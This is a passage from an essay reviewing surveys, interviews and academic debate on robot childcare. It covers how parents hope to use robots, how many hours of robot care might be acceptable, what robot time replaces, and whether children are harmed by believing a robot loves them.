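Parents who might use a robot nanny are more interested. In *Can Robots Help Working Parents with Childcare?*, Lee, Lee and Lee (2021) surveyed 624 parents in South Korean families with two working parents and children aged 3 to 12. The parents rated how much they wanted a robot to help with their child's social skills, education and entertainment, and to connect them with childcare experts. Wanting help with social skills had the strongest link to a favourable attitude to robots (0.45 on a scale where 1 is very strong), followed by wanting expert advice (0.22) and entertainment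 (0.13). Wanting help with education had almost no link (0.06).

Taken alone, the wish for education and the wish for entertainment each had a correlation of about 0.46 with liking robots. The effect of wanting education disappeared only when the model included all four wishes together, because parents who wanted one tended to want the others. Its disappearance therefore doesn't show that these parents didn't care about education. In a separate survey of 21 people who had already used such robots, 14 named education as a reason, nine named play and only four named social skills.

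If the larger survey is accurate about social skills, parents hope robots will help with what the Sharkeys thought robots would do worst. One item in the questionnaire was about helping children develop empathy.

In interviews, parents tend to describe more modest uses. Several in *Parental Acceptance of Children’s Storytelling Robots* imagined the robot filling in for them on a busy evening. One mother wanted ten minutes to pack lunches while the robot read a story, and another was happy to let it reread a book she was tired of. Six parents in *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion* wanted ideas for play at home. A parent in *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care* already used the Chinese chatbot Doubao to get "15 quiet minutes" to cook dinner. Another praised AI because it could repeat an explanation endlessly without getting emotional.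 That patience is close to what Bryson feared some children would come to prefer to people.

### How many hours?

Nearly all the commentators in 2010 agreed that a robot should not raise a child alone. The Sharkeys conceded that a couple of hours a day was probably no worse than television if the robot's behaviour was suitably limited. The dispute is about how much care between those extremes is acceptable, and whether even a couple of hours a day is safe. According to the Sharkeys, two commentators, Zoll and Spielhagen, thought even short periods with a robot might affect a child's attachments, because a machine that responds to her, unlike a television, invites a relationship. They also wanted proof that robots did children good, not just that they did no harm.

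The Korean survey gives some idea of the gaps in childcare that parents need to fill. Lee and colleagues sorted the parents into four groups by their habits. In three groups, children spent an average of 15 to 36 minutes a day alone. In the fourth group, of 204 parents, children spent more than four hours a day alone, but their average age was about nine and a half. Long absences do occur, but mostly with children older than the babies and preschoolers the Sharkeys had in mind. Lee and colleagues did not ask how many of those hours the parents would give to a robot.

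There is very little evidence about what such hours would do. The Sharkeys, Bryson, Petters and colleagues, Prescott, and Evers and Farisco (in *On the Possible Impact of Robotic Childcare on Children's Brain Development*) cite no study that measured children's attachment to their parents before and after months of regular care by a robot. In the longest relevant study that the Sharkeys describe, a small humanoid called QRIO spent five months in a day-care centre. Toddlers hugged and touched it more than they did a teddy bear, and the researchers said the toddlers came to treat it as a peer. But teachers cared for the children throughout, and affection for a robot is not evidence that a child has become less attached to her mother. Dosso and colleagues cite a 2020 review that found most studies of companion robots were short and few examined the effect on the user.

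Researchers could run a useful study without leaving any child alone. They could recruit families who wanted a robot, give one to half of them immediately and have the rest wait six months. They would log how many hours each robot was used and observe, before and after, whom each child went to when upset. The study could show whether the bond with parents begins to weaken within six months, though not what happens over a whole childhood.

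### A parent or a screen?

An hour with a robot could be better or worse for a child depending on what she would have done otherwise. Bryson assumed she would have watched television. The chatbot that kept a child talking while dinner cooked may well have replaced a screen, or just a bored wait in the kitchen. The robot that rereads a favourite book replaces a parent. Small children learn new words from hearing the same book again, and they may also like having their father's attention while he reads it, so this chore may not be worth delegating.

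Evers and Farisco therefore propose judging each use by the type of care, its context and its extent. A robot that sings a lullaby doesn't greatly concern them. They worry more about robots replacing care that depends on a human body, because babies need touch, smell and eye contact. They also worry that children could get so used to robots that they find human emotions frightening. Their evidence on brain development comes partly from animals whose eyes researchers kept shut in early life. It shows that a young brain needs stimulation, but an hour with a robot deprives a child of far less than those animals lost.

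Their point about context is stronger. In Sweden, 86% of children aged one to five were enrolled in nurseries in 2022, so a robot in the evening would take up some of the little time that many children have with their parents. In Italy, where nurseries had room for at most 28% of children in 2021, a robot could give mothers time to work or study. Evers and Farisco fear that a government might replace good nurseries with cheaper home robots. The Sharkeys had similarly objected that the argument that robots are better than nothing could spread to places that really need more staff. Bryson has since also considered robots for understaffed nurseries, in an essay with Ronny Bogani. The Hertie School's *In Wired, Joanna J. Bryson discusses the future of AI for childcare* describes the essay as covering both drawbacks and advantages.

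The surveys record how parents hope to use a robot, but they don't measure what parents stop doing once they have one. For a few weeks before and after a robot arrives, families could keep a simple diary of who reads, plays and talks with the child. This would be better evidence than either side has offered.

### Is it a harm if the child thinks the robot cares?

Suppose Nora spends an hour a day with a robot, her parents are as attentive as ever, and she believes that the robot loves her. The Sharkeys quote the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who was writing about robot pets for elderly people. He argued that people have a weak duty to see the world as it is, and that makers of robot pets wrongly encourage them to fail in that duty. The Sharkeys were less strict and judged an illusion by its use and consequences.

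Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse took the opposite view in *Time will tell why it is too early to worry* (2010). They pointed out that carers often create false beliefs in children. But parents who tell a child about the tooth fairy choose the story, know the child and can tell her the truth when she is ready. A company that tells a child its robot loves her has something to sell, and her parents may believe the claim too.

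Evers and Farisco leave open whether imitated joy could do a child as much good as real joy. They note that human carers also fake cheerfulness when they are tired. But when a tired father fakes a smile, his daughter is usually still right to think he loves her, which matters more than his mood.

Experiments can show how firmly children hold a false belief, though not whether the belief is bad in itself. In one study that the Sharkeys cite, about two-thirds of preschoolers said that Sony's robot dog AIBO had mental states. They gave much the same answers about a stuffed dog, so some of them may have been pretending. Yet researchers saw children mistreat the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. The Sharkeys took this as a sign that the robot seemed more alive. It may also have been a little frightening, since the children were more apprehensive around it.

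Companies could avoid much of this dispute by not claiming that their robots love children. Judging by the Dutch experiments, this honesty would only slightly weaken children's friendships with the robots, and a child who is a little less attached may find it easier to leave her robot when her father comes home.
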